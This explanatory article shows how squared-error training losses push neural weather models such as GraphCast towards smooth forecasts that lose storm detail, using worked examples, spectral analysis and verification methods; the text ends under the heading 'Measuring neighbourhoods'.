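# Why pixel-wise training losses can optimise the wrong thing in neural weather forecasting, and what better objectives look like

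## How neural weather models are trained and judged

Neural weather models are machine-learning systems that forecast from patterns in decades of weather records. The older method, numerical weather prediction, solves the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics on a supercomputer. Both methods start from an estimate of the present atmosphere and step it forward in time. Since 2022, neural models have caught up with and passed the best physics-based systems on many standard measures of accuracy, and several weather services now run them every day.

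To train a neural weather model, developers choose a loss, a formula that measures how far a forecast is from what happened, and use an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce it. Most of the first successful global models used a pixel-wise loss, which computes the error at each grid point separately and then averages the errors. These models produced very good results, but a pixel-wise loss favours smooth forecasts when the future is uncertain, whereas forecasters want to know a storm's position, structure and strength. How much this matters, and what could replace the pixel-wise loss, depends on details of how developers build and test the models.

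### The atmosphere as a grid of numbers

A weather field is one quantity, such as air temperature two metres above the ground, with a value at every point of a grid covering the globe. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model whose approach much later work followed, used a grid with a point every quarter of a degree (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). This gave 721 latitudes by 1,440 longitudes, or 1,038,240 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point had values for five surface quantities (temperature, two components of wind, sea-level pressure and precipitation) and for six atmospheric quantities at each of 37 pressure levels. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million for one state of the global weather.

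The term "pixel-wise" comes from digital images. A digital photograph is also a grid, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue, and a pixel corresponds to a grid point in a weather model. Unlike pixels, however, the weather model's grid cells vary in area. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a cell at 60° north covers only half the area of a cell at the equator, and a fair average has to allow for this difference.

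No network of instruments measures all these quantities everywhere, so developers train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. They usually use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), for each 12-hour window ECMWF takes a forecast started from the previous window and corrects it with satellite and direct observations, a step called data assimilation. The result is a best guess of the atmosphere's state, available hourly from 1940 to the present.

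ERA5 is thus partly a simulation, and it is more accurate for some quantities than for others. Its rainfall sometimes differs greatly from rain gauge measurements. For this reason, Lam and colleagues left precipitation out of their main evaluation of GraphCast, although they trained the model to predict it. A network that reduced its training error to zero would reproduce ERA5's rainfall, including its errors.

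### From six hours to ten days

GraphCast takes two weather states, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead:

$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = \text{GraphCast}(X^t, X^{t-1})$$

Inside the network, an encoder transfers the grid values to a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. A processor then passes information between connected nodes in 16 rounds. Some connections span large distances, so distant regions can influence one another within a few rounds. A decoder converts the result back to the grid as a change to add to the current state. The prediction at any one point therefore draws on conditions over a wide area, even though the training loss is pixel-wise.

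GraphCast forecasts more than six hours ahead by taking its own prediction as input and predicting again, which is called rollout. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Each step's errors carry into the next, so a model that is very accurate at six hours can still have large errors by day five.

Lam and colleagues dealt with this by including rollouts in training. They first trained GraphCast for 300,000 parameter updates on single six-hour steps. Over a further 11,000 updates, they lengthened the rollout from two steps to twelve, adding one step every thousand updates, and computed the error at every step. Each update took account of how early errors affected later ones. Longer training rollouts improved accuracy at long lead times but made the forecasts blurrier. The training rollouts stopped at three days, so the loss did not directly measure errors in the last seven days of a ten-day forecast.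 Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, and the trained model produces a forecast in less than a minute on one.

### The training loss

The quantity that GraphCast's training reduced is a weighted mean squared error (MSE):

$$L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\;\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\;\sum_{j\in J} s_j\,w_j\,a_i\left(\hat{x}_{i,j}^{\,d+\tau}-x_{i,j}^{\,d+\tau}\right)^2$$

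The bracket at the end is the difference between the forecast value $\hat{x}$ and the ERA5 value $x$, for one variable $j$ at one grid point $i$. Squaring makes a two-degree error count four times as much as a one-degree error. The sums run over all variables and levels $J$, all grid points $G$, the $T$ steps of the rollout and a batch $D$ of starting dates.

Three weights multiply each squared error:

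- $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell, scaled to average one. This is the latitude weighting, and it prevents the crowded polar points from dominating.
- $s_j$ puts different quantities on a common footing. It is one divided by the variance of the variable's six-hourly changes, so that pressure in pascals and humidity in kilograms per kilogram become comparable.
- $w_j$ expresses importance. For atmospheric variables it is proportional to pressure, which gives the 1,000-hectopascal level near the ground twenty times the weight of the 50-hectopascal level in the stratosphere. Among surface variables, two-metre temperature gets 1.0 and each of the others 0.1.

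The importance weights add up to 7.4, so precipitation has little more than 1% of the total. Lam and colleagues tuned the surface weights until accuracy was roughly comparable across variables. That is a sensible engineering criterion, but it doesn't account for how much damage floods or gales do. The weights also seem to have affected where the finished model is accurate. Levels at 50 hectopascals and higher up in the atmosphere carry 0.66% of the weight, and the cases in which GraphCast did worse than HRES, ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast, were concentrated in the stratosphere. This is what one would expect if the low weights had reduced accuracy there, though it doesn't prove that they did.

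Each term in the formula involves only one grid point. Shuffling the million cells of the forecast map and the ERA5 map in the same way, with each cell keeping its area weight, would erase every storm and front but leave the loss unchanged.

### One forecast or many

GraphCast is deterministic, meaning that it produces a single forecast from a given starting state. The weather is still uncertain, because small errors in the starting state grow quickly. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that mid-latitude weather can be predicted at most around 15 days ahead, with a practical limit today of around ten.

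Since the 1990s, weather services have responded with ensembles, which are sets of typically 10 to 100 forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different states and sometimes use slightly different model physics. Suppose a storm might strike the coast north or south of a port. A deterministic forecast gives only one landfall location. If 15 members of a 50-member ensemble bring damaging wind to the port, its managers can estimate a 30% chance of that wind.

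A neural model can use random numbers to produce different ensemble members. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how developers inject noise into the network during training, and the network learns to turn it into plausible variations in the weather. Each new sample of noise at forecast time then produces a new member.

### Measuring detail scale by scale

An error averaged over the globe does not show whether a forecast has realistic detail. To check this, meteorologists separate a field into waves of different lengths, much as an audio engineer separates sound into bass and treble. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. Each has a total wavenumber $k$, and a larger $k$ means finer detail; $k=100$ corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km. The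 coefficient $\alpha_x(k,l)$ gives the strength and position of each wave in a field $x$, where $l$ labels the patterns that share the same $k$.

The power spectrum adds up the squared strengths at each scale:

$$\text{PSD}_k(x)=\sum_l |\alpha_x(k,l)|^2$$

If a temperature field combines a continental-scale wave with an amplitude of 10 degrees and a ripple with an amplitude of 1 degree that repeats every 400 km, its spectrum has 100 times as much power at the continental scale as at 400 km. This is because power is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

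The amplitude ratio compares a forecast $x$ with the truth $y$ at one scale:

$$r_k=\sqrt{\text{PSD}_k(x)/\text{PSD}_k(y)}$$

If a forecast's fine detail at the 400 km scale has ripples of half a degree where the real ones measure 1 degree, its amplitude ratio at that scale is 0.5.

Coherence is the correlation between forecast and truth at one scale:

$$\text{Coh}_k(x,y)=\frac{\sum_l \text{Re}\left(\alpha_x(k,l)\,\alpha_y^*(k,l)\right)}{\sqrt{\text{PSD}_k(x)\,\text{PSD}_k(y)}}$$

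Here Re takes the real part and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, so the sum is largest when the waves line up. The half-degree ripples are too weak, but their coherence is 1 if their crests are in the right places. Restoring them to full strength but shifting them 100 km sideways, a quarter of a wavelength, raises the amplitude ratio to 1 and lowers the coherence to 0. A forecast can therefore have a perfect power spectrum even when all its ripples are in the wrong place.

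### Loss, score and purpose

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. A score is a measure that people compute on weather data not used in training, to judge the finished model. The purpose is what someone wants the forecast for. Much of the argument about pixel-wise training goes wrong when people confuse the loss, the score and the purpose.

GraphCast's training loss was the weighted MSE above, computed over rollouts of up to three days. Its main evaluation scores were the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, and the anomaly correlation coefficient, which measures how well the forecast's departures from the normal climate match the real ones. Lam and colleagues computed RMSE for 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time, up to ten days ahead, and GraphCast beat HRES on 90.3% of them. Because RMSE is so close to the training loss,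 this result is strong evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the forecasts serve every need.

Separate tests measured how well GraphCast predicted tropical cyclones, extreme heat and atmospheric rivers (the narrow bands that carry most of the water vapour moving towards the poles). It had not been trained specifically for any of these. It placed cyclones more accurately than HRES, and the difference was significant from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead. This improvement is useful for warnings, but track error measures only where a cyclone goes, and people in its path also need to know how hard the wind will blow.

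The loss and the score also differ for a technical reason. Training adjusts the model in small steps, so it needs a loss that changes gradually with the output. A score doesn't need this property, so it can be a count of missed storms, or the distance between the recorded storm centre and the one a tracking program finds in the forecast.

Scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. ERA5 data for 00 UTC include observations made up to nine hours later, whereas an operational forecast can use only those made up to three hours later. Lam and colleagues started GraphCast's test forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC to remove this advantage. Rasp and colleagues estimate that it is worth up to 5% of RMSE. They also warn that no set of metrics can fully describe a good forecast, and they designed their benchmark to have no single overall ranking.

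ECMWF encountered this problem in 2026 with the second version of its neural model, AIFS. According to Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, the deterministic version became partially less smooth and produced more realistic vertical motion in the tropics, but these improvements "did not translate directly into better verification scores". A developer who looked only at the scores would therefore have had little reason to make the change. The evidence for realism comes from diagnostics of the circulation, which don't show whether the new forecasts helped anyone make better decisions.

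### Where the field stands in late 2026

Neural models have moved from research into daily service, in both deterministic and ensemble form.

| System | Weather service | Type | Operational start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | Deterministic | February 2025 |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | Ensemble, 51 members | July 2025 |
| AIGFS | NOAA, United States | Deterministic | December 2025 |
| AIGEFS | NOAA, United States | Ensemble | December 2025 |
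| HGEFS | NOAA, United States | Ensemble of AI and physics-based members | December 2025 |
| AICON | DWD, Germany | Deterministic | March 2026 |

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both AIFS models to version 2 and switched off the outside models it had been running experimentally, including GraphCast (ECMWF, 2026). GraphCast is still used in adapted form in the United States, where NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes AIGEFS as a fine-tuned version of a GraphCast ensemble model.

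The German weather service (DWD) trained AICON on its own reanalysis, which covers 15 years of global weather at 13 km resolution and three-hour intervals (DWD, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). In *AICON* (2025), Prill and Jacob describe a GraphCast-like design that DWD trained without rollout. They estimate that a 180-hour forecast uses 0.13 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 60 for ICON, DWD's physics-based model.

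The US National Hurricane Center uses Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasts. *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the forecasting system produced 50 scenarios at a time in the 2025 season and 1,000 in 2026. Google DeepMind released the model's weights in August.

ECMWF, DWD and NOAA still run physics-based models, and the neural models depend on them. AIFS starts each forecast from the analysis that ECMWF's physics-based system produces. Clare and colleagues report that when ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with the analysis from its upgraded physics-based system, errors in two-metre temperature rose by up to 20%, and the developers had to fine-tune the network on the new data.

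Developers have also moved away from squared error for the ensembles. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains that the developers trained AIFS ENS on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure for probability forecasts, and that Google DeepMind adopted the same approach. In version 2, ECMWF replaced that loss with one that works at several spatial scales.

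## Why squared error favours a smooth forecast

When several futures are possible, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their average, known as the conditional mean. Averaging keeps what the possible futures have in common, such as a broad area of low pressure, and blurs what differs between them, such as the exact line of a front. Because the smoothness of neural forecasts comes from the squared-error loss, a larger network or a longer weather record would not remove it.

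### The best forecast under squared error

Take one quantity at one grid point. Let $X$ stand for everything the model receives at the start of the forecast, $Y$ for the value that later occurs, and $c$ for the forecast. The same $X$ can lead to many values of $Y$, because the starting analysis contains errors, the grid misses small features and the atmosphere amplifies both. Let $m=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ be the average of those values. The forecast error is $(Y-m)+(m-c)$, and squaring and averaging it gives

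$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2\mid X]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2\mid X]+2(m-c)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-m\mid X]+(m-c)^2$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2\mid X]=\text{Var}(Y\mid X)+(m-c)^2$$

The variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread and does not depend on $c$. The second term is zero when $c=m$ and positive otherwise, so only the conditional mean minimises the expected squared error.

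A pixel-wise squared error adds up one such expression for every variable at every grid point. Each expression depends only on the forecast for that variable at that point, so the total is lowest when every forecast value equals its own conditional mean. GraphCast's area and importance weights are positive multipliers, so they don't change this optimum. The weights can still affect a real network's accuracy, because limited capacity and only a few decades of training data keep it from reaching the optimum.

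Nothing in the proof requires the resulting map to be a possible state of the atmosphere.

### A storm with several possible locations

Suppose a storm of strength 10 will fill one of two grid cells, each equally likely, and leave the other at zero. A forecast that puts the full storm in one cell has an even chance of being exactly right. If the storm appears in the other cell, both cells are wrong by 10 and the total squared error is 200, so the expected error is 100. A forecast of no storm is always wrong by 10 in one cell, so its error is also 100. A forecast of strength 5 in both cells is wrong by 5 in each, wherever the storm appears, so its error is 25 + 25 = 50. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error therefore shows two half-strength storms, which cannot happen.

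With four cells, a forecast of the full storm in one cell is wrong three times out of four, and its expected squared error rises to 150. Forecasting no storm still gives 100, so it now scores better than forecasting the full storm. The average forecast has a strength of 2.5 in every cell. Its squared error is 56.25 in the cell where the storm occurs and 6.25 in each of the other three, or 75 in total.

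| Forecast | Squared error, two cells | Squared error, four cells | Absolute error, four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm in one cell | 100 | 150 | 15 |
| No storm | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Average strength in every cell | 50 | 75 | 15 |

Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to be in any one of $n$ cells. The expected squared error, summed over the cells, is $200(1-1/n)$ for a forecast that puts the full storm in one cell, 100 for a forecast of no storm, and $100(1-1/n)$ for the average of the possible outcomes. With 20 cells, the average forecast has a strength of 0.5 in every cell and an expected error of 95, while the forecast of a realistic storm has an expected error of 190.

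A forecaster could instead draw a single storm in the most likely cell. If the storm has probability $p$ of being there, drawing it at full strength gives an expected error of $200(1-p)$, which is lower than a blank map's only when $p$ is more than one half. The strength that minimises the expected error is $10p$, so the less certain the location, the weaker the forecast storm.

Changing from squared to absolute error does not help. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, the value with half the probability on either side of it. If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of four cells, each cell has a three-in-four chance of staying at zero, so the median is zero everywhere and the best forecast has no storm. The forecast can show a storm only in a cell that has at least an even chance of receiving it.

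Subich and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GraphCast on the same schedule, one with squared error and one with absolute error. Both copies still smoothed fine scales too much, and absolute error gave only moderately more detail, at wavelengths between about 250 and 1,250 km. For a quantity such as temperature, whose possible values often scatter fairly evenly around their average, the median and the mean are close together. That would explain why changing the error made so little difference.

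### The double penalty

When a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, the mistake adds to the squared error twice, once where the storm occurred and once where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and they were concerned about it long before neural models existed. *The WGNE survey of verification methods for numerical prediction of weather elements* (Bougeault, 2003) reported the common observation that high-resolution models scored worse than coarse ones. Finer grids produced stronger and sharper features, so the inevitable errors of place and timing led to a larger RMSE. Bougeault cited a 1983 discussion of the problem by Anthes and a 1976 paper by Glahn on avoiding "playing the scores". In 1995 Hoffman and colleagues proposed separating forecast error into a part due to displacement and a remainder, and a later report for NASA, *Distortion Representation of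 Forecast Errors*, developed the idea into an algorithm.

In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, Goeber and Wilson at the Met Office compared two forecasts of an idealised area of rain. One was sharp, with the right size and strength, but shifted sideways. The other was flat, with half the strength over a region twice as wide. The sharp forecast had the lower RMSE only if it overlapped more than three quarters of the real rain, so a band of rain 40 km wide would have to be forecast within 10 km of its true position.

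Scores that count hits and misses can also favour a smooth forecast. In another of Goeber and Wilson's examples, rain falls in one of nine boxes. A sharp forecast puts it in the wrong box, and a smooth forecast spreads lighter rain over four boxes, including the right one. They scored both with the equitable threat score, which compares hits with misses and false alarms after allowing for chance. For rain above 1 mm, the smooth forecast scores 0.16 and the sharp one −0.06. For rain above 4 mm, the smooth forecast scores 0 and the sharp one −0.06, even though the smooth forecast never predicts that much rain.

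For physics-based models, the double penalty was mainly a problem of evaluation, because their equations generate storms at full strength regardless of how the forecasts are later scored. But when a neural network is trained on squared error, the penalty affects the forecasts themselves. Subich and colleagues point out that it encourages the network to weaken whatever it cannot predict.

### How much smoothing is optimal

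Subich and colleagues calculated the optimal amount of weakening for a single variable. Let the truth $Y$ have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Let the forecast $X$ also average zero, with a standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$ with the truth. Expanding the square $(X-Y)^2$ leaves three averages to work out. The average of $X^2$ is $s^2$, that of $Y^2$ is 1 and that of $XY$ is $s\rho$, so the expected squared error is

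$$\text{MSE}=s^2+1-2s\rho$$

Completing the square turns this into $(s-\rho)^2+1-\rho^2$. For a given correlation, the error is lowest when $s=\rho$, where it equals $1-\rho^2$. The error is $2(1-\rho)$ for a forecast with realistic variability ($s=1$) and 1 for a constant forecast at the long-term average ($s=0$).

| Correlation $\rho$ | Error at the best strength, $1-\rho^2$ | Error at full strength, $2(1-\rho)$ |
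|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 |

Smoothing hardly helps a good forecast. It lowers the error by 5% when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, and by 35% when it is 0.3. The full-strength forecast beats a constant one only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. Forecasters already use this threshold. According to a user guide from ECMWF (2015), a forecast with an anomaly correlation of 50% has the same error as one based on the climatological average.

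The result does not depend on the details of weather or neural networks. Goeber and Wilson had derived it for physics-based models, and they called deliberately smoothing a forecast to improve its RMSE "hedging". *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) derives it again for a skill score based on squared error. In that version, the best spread is still the correlation times the observed spread, even when the forecast's overall average is wrong.

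The one-variable formula also agrees with the proof for the conditional mean. The covariance between a conditional mean and the truth equals the variance of the conditional mean, so $s\rho=s^2$ and $s=\rho$. We can use the formula to check a real model, because we can measure both the strength of its forecasts and their correlation with the truth. The formula implies that a model should become sharper as it becomes more accurate.

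### Why fine detail goes first

The same calculation works separately for each spatial scale of a map. By Parseval's theorem, the area-weighted squared error over the grid equals the squared error added up over spherical harmonic waves. Subich and colleagues grouped the waves by total wavenumber $k$ and obtained

$$\text{MSE}(x,y)=\sum_k\left[\text{PSD}_k(x)+\text{PSD}_k(y)-2\sqrt{\text{PSD}_k(x)\,\text{PSD}_k(y)}\;\text{Coh}_k(x,y)\right]$$

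Dividing the bracket by the truth's power at that scale gives $r_k^2+1-2r_k\text{Coh}_k$, which is the one-variable formula with the amplitude ratio $r_k$ in place of $s$ and the coherence in place of $\rho$. For a given coherence, the error at each scale is lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence. Suppose a model's coherence is 0.95 for continental waves and 0.3 for ripples 400 km long. Its squared error is lowest when it forecasts continental waves at 95% of their real amplitude and ripples at 30%. Because power is the square of amplitude, the ripples lose 91% of their power.

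Coherence is usually lower at fine scales, because the same position error is a larger fraction of a short wavelength than of a long one. Shifting a wave of length $\lambda$ by a distance $d$ reduces its coherence to $\cos(2\pi d/\lambda)$. A shift of 50 km leaves a coherence of 0.997 for a 4,000 km wave, 0.71 for a 400 km wave and zero for a 200 km wave.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, express this as a scale-dependent double penalty. For a wave of amplitude $A$ and wavenumber $k$, misplaced by an angle $\Delta\theta$ around the globe, the squared error is

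$$A^2\left[1-\cos(k\,\Delta\theta)\right]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}A^2k^2\Delta\theta^2$$

Garg and colleagues calculate that a 50 km displacement produces 1,600 times as much squared error at wavenumber 200, the scale of a thunderstorm system, as it does for a planetary wave at wavenumber 5. The approximation on the right is too rough for so large a shift at wavenumber 200, and the exact formula gives about 1,300. Leaving the wave out produces an error of $A^2/2$, so omitting it gives a lower error than misplacing it once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, where the coherence falls to 0.5. Garg and colleagues put this threshold at about half a wavelength, but their formula implies a sixth.

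Smoothing increases with lead time because errors grow fastest at fine scales and later affect larger ones. A forecast therefore loses its fine detail first and its larger features some days later. Garg and colleagues prove that the average power missing from the conditional mean at each scale equals the variance that cannot be predicted from the starting state. Their proof uses the law of total variance, by which the variance of a quantity is the variance of its conditional mean plus the average variance around that mean.

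They then ran ten neural models from ERA5 starting states on 30 dates. The seven models trained on squared error all lost fine-scale power as lead time grew, despite having very different network designs. Garg and colleagues measured this on maps of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, which show the large-scale flow. After one day, the forecasts' power was close to that of ERA5 down to wavelengths of about 270 km. By day five, it had fallen below half of ERA5's at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 at about 1,300 km. The other three models kept their fine-scale power. Two use CRPS, and the third, Atlas, is a diffusion model, which generates a forecast by removing noise from a random field in small steps. Atlas had too much fine-scale power, and the excess grew with lead time.

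Seven designs share the pattern, which is good evidence that network architecture is not the main cause. The contrast with the other three models is weaker evidence about the effect of the loss alone, because those models generate random samples of possible weather, while the seven each produce a single forecast. One of the seven, Pangu-Weather, also had excess power at some fine scales, which the theorem does not explain. The comparison did not test the exact equality in the theorem, because that would require a separate estimate of the unpredictable variance.

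GraphCast's forecasts of two-metre temperature are an exception that supports this explanation. Subich and colleagues found very little smoothing in them, and they attribute this to the strong influence of elevation, which the model receives as an input. Mountains and valleys produce fine detail in a temperature map, but their positions are known, so removing that detail would raise the squared error.

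### Smoothing during training

Subich and colleagues also tracked how the smoothing developed during training. They took a one-degree version of GraphCast trained on the original schedule and compared its amplitude ratio and coherence at successive stages. The comparison was for temperature at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 km above sea level, at wavenumber 100, which corresponds to wavelengths of about 400 km. After a rapid adjustment from the network's initially random output, the two curves stayed close together. The network first smoothed these waves, then slowly restored part of their amplitude as it learned to predict them.

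The curves are strong evidence for the derivation because it predicts this match with no adjustable parameters, but they cover only one variable at one scale in a coarse version of the model. Subich and colleagues conclude that conventional networks learn to smooth fine scales more quickly than they learn to predict them, so a half-trained model is smoother than its architecture requires.

When training was extended to rollouts of up to 72 hours, smoothing increased at the longer lead times. Single-step training reduces only the error at six hours, when 400 km waves are still fairly predictable. Running that network 12 times does not generally produce the average of the possible states at 72 hours, because in a nonlinear system the average outcome differs from the outcome of an average starting state. Training on the whole rollout pushes the 72-hour forecast towards the 72-hour average, which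 contains less fine detail. This would explain the blurring that Lam and colleagues saw with longer training rollouts.

### Tests with known futures

The real atmosphere never repeats a state exactly, so nobody can observe the full range of futures that could follow from one state. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (Ding, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on two artificial systems that can generate as many futures as needed.

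The first was a finite-state Markov process, which jumps between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Ding and colleagues spaced 3, 10 or 100 states evenly between −1 and 1, drew the jump probabilities at random, and simulated between 100,000 and 500,000 jumps. They then trained two small networks on these jumps. One predicted the next value and minimised squared error. The other gave a probability for every possible next state and minimised cross-entropy, which is lowest when those probabilities are correct.

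The two networks had almost the same RMSE, 0.579 and 0.577 with 100 states. With three states, the squared-error network predicted about 0.75 when the system was at 0, and about 0.50 when it was at 1. The system can only be at −1, 0 or 1, so neither forecast could come true. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each network's implied probabilities were from the real ones, and is zero for a perfect match. It was between 8.38 and 14.81 for the squared-error network and at most 0.017 for the cross-entropy network. Much of this gap arises because each single-value forecast was converted into a 100% probability for the nearest state. The similar RMSEs are more informative, because they show that RMSE could not distinguish a network that had learned the probabilities from one that had learned only the average outcome.

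The second system was a simulated fluid in which two layers slide past each other and the boundary between them rolls up into vortices. Ding and colleagues ran it 200 times from the same initial state, adding tiny random disturbances after every step so that the runs drifted apart. They used 180 runs for training and validation and 20 for testing. The forecasting models were two networks with the same basic design, one trained with squared error to produce a single forecast and the other a diffusion model that draws random samples from the possible futures.

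The squared-error network had the lower validation RMSE, 0.0904 against 0.1089. In longer rollouts, its forecasts lost small vortices and sharp gradients, and their fine-scale power fell far below the simulation's. Individual diffusion samples stayed much closer to the simulation's spectrum. When Ding and colleagues averaged ten diffusion samples from the same starting state, the result looked like the squared-error forecast and had almost the same power spectrum. This is the study's most direct evidence that averaging removes fine detail, because the individual samples had realistic detail.

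The smooth forecasts also failed to conserve total momentum along the layers, which should stay constant in this system. The simulation kept it constant to within 0.05%. It rose by roughly 2 to 5% in the squared-error forecasts, while representative diffusion samples stayed within 0.5% of the simulation. Averaging can cause this drift because momentum is density times velocity, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Ordinary network errors could also contribute, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

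Ding and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in deterministic forecasting itself, whichever regression loss is used. A single forecast cannot express how uncertain it is, but their experiments do not show that it must be smooth, because both used only squared error for the deterministic network. Subich and colleagues obtained sharp deterministic forecasts from GraphCast by adjusting the loss.

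## Position, structure and intensity: what forecasters look for and what smooth forecasts lose

Squared error combines every kind of mistake into one number, but forecasters usually want to know which kind a model makes. Predicting a thunderstorm in the wrong valley requires a different correction from predicting it in the right valley at half its actual strength. Meteorologists have therefore developed separate measures of position, structure and intensity. Results from these measures suggest that neural models often preserve position better than structure or intensity.

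### Good forecasts and realistic forecasts

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. A forecast has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision. A forecaster who expects one severe storm but draws two weak ones to improve the RMSE, a measure of quality, gives up consistency.

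Murphy described nine aspects of forecast quality, according to a verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. They include accuracy, bias, correlation with the observations, and sharpness, which is the tendency to predict extreme values. Murphy warned that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality unless people take these aspects into account.

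In the guide's example, a high-resolution model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong places. The forecast does poorly on most standard scores, yet it could be very useful to someone writing a public forecast for the region. By contrast, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value.

Neural models have added the question of whether a forecast looks like real weather. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, builds on Murphy's essay and separates three types of realism:

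- Functional realism is closeness to what happened on a particular occasion. RMSE measures it.
- Structural realism is agreement with the observations' statistics, such as their average and their variability. Power spectra help to test it.
- Physical realism is compatibility with the known laws of nature.

A forecast that always matched the observations would have the right position, structure and intensity. One with only realistic structure could be wrong every day, but it would always show weather that could have occurred.

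For deterministic forecasts, functional and structural realism can conflict. Correcting a forecast's average error lowers its squared error, but restoring its missing variability can raise the squared error. Ben-Bouallègue calls this the accuracy versus activity trade-off. It follows from the formula for optimal smoothing, which shows that an uncertain forecast has the lowest squared error when its variations are damped.

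Generative models, which produce random samples of possible weather, sometimes create features that are statistically plausible but obviously wrong to someone who understands the phenomenon. Ben-Bouallègue notes that standard scores usually miss these features, so experts have to examine individual forecasts.

### Different errors in the same storm

Suppose a storm drops 4, 8 and 4 mm of rain on three neighbouring cells in a line of ten. The table compares five forecasts of it.

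| Forecast | Rain in cells 1 to 10 (mm) | Total squared error | Cells above 6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 5 |
| Displaced | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 | 192 | 8 |
| Too weak | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 24 | none |
| Broken up | 0, 0, 4, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 64 | 5 |
| Smoothed | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 28 | none |
| No storm | 0 everywhere | 96 | none |

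Displacement is the distance between a feature's forecast and real positions, which is three cells for the displaced storm. Intensity is the feature's strength, such as its peak or total rainfall. Spatial structure is the arrangement of the rain, such as one solid band or scattered showers. The broken-up storm has the correct centre, peak and total, but the wrong structure.

Event placement is where a forecast crosses a threshold that matters to someone, compared with where the weather crosses it. It depends on both position and intensity. If a flood warning requires more than 6 mm, the weak storm is in the right place but still misses the event. The displaced storm misses cell 5 but gives the right warning for a county that covers all ten cells.

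The weak and smoothed forecasts have the lowest squared errors, although neither would trigger the warning. The displaced forecast has twice the error of a blank map.

### Measuring storms as objects

The distortion approach of Hoffman and colleagues (1995) shifts or gently warps the forecast map and rescales its strength to match the observed map as closely as possible. The size of the shift measures displacement error, and the rescaling measures intensity error. The remaining mismatch, or residual, includes errors of structure. In the example, moving the displaced storm three cells to the left removes all of its error, and doubling the strength of the weak storm removes all of that storm's error. No shift improves the smoothed storm, and the best rescaling reduces its squared error only from 28 to about 25.

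Object-based methods first pick out individual storms, usually as connected areas above a threshold. SAL compares their structure, amplitude and location:

- Amplitude (A) is the difference between the forecast and observed average rainfall, divided by the mean of the two. It runs from −2 to 2.
- Location (L) combines the distance between the two centres of mass with the difference in how widely the storms scatter around those centres. It runs from 0 to 2.
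- Structure (S) compares each storm's total rainfall divided by its peak. This ratio is high for broad, flat storms and low for compact ones. Like A, S runs from −2 to 2.

A perfect forecast scores zero on all three SAL components. The displaced storm has a location error of 0.33, and the weak storm has an amplitude error of −0.67. The smoothed storm has a structure error of 0.67 because it is too broad and flat. The broken-up storm has a structure error of −0.67 because its pieces are too compact, and a location error of 0.22 because they are too scattered.

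The Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE) matches individual forecast storms with observed ones. It usually smooths both maps, applies a threshold to find the storms, and compares their positions, areas, orientations and intensities. A forecaster can see, for instance, that a model put a squall line 40 km too far east or gave it the wrong orientation.

### Measuring neighbourhoods

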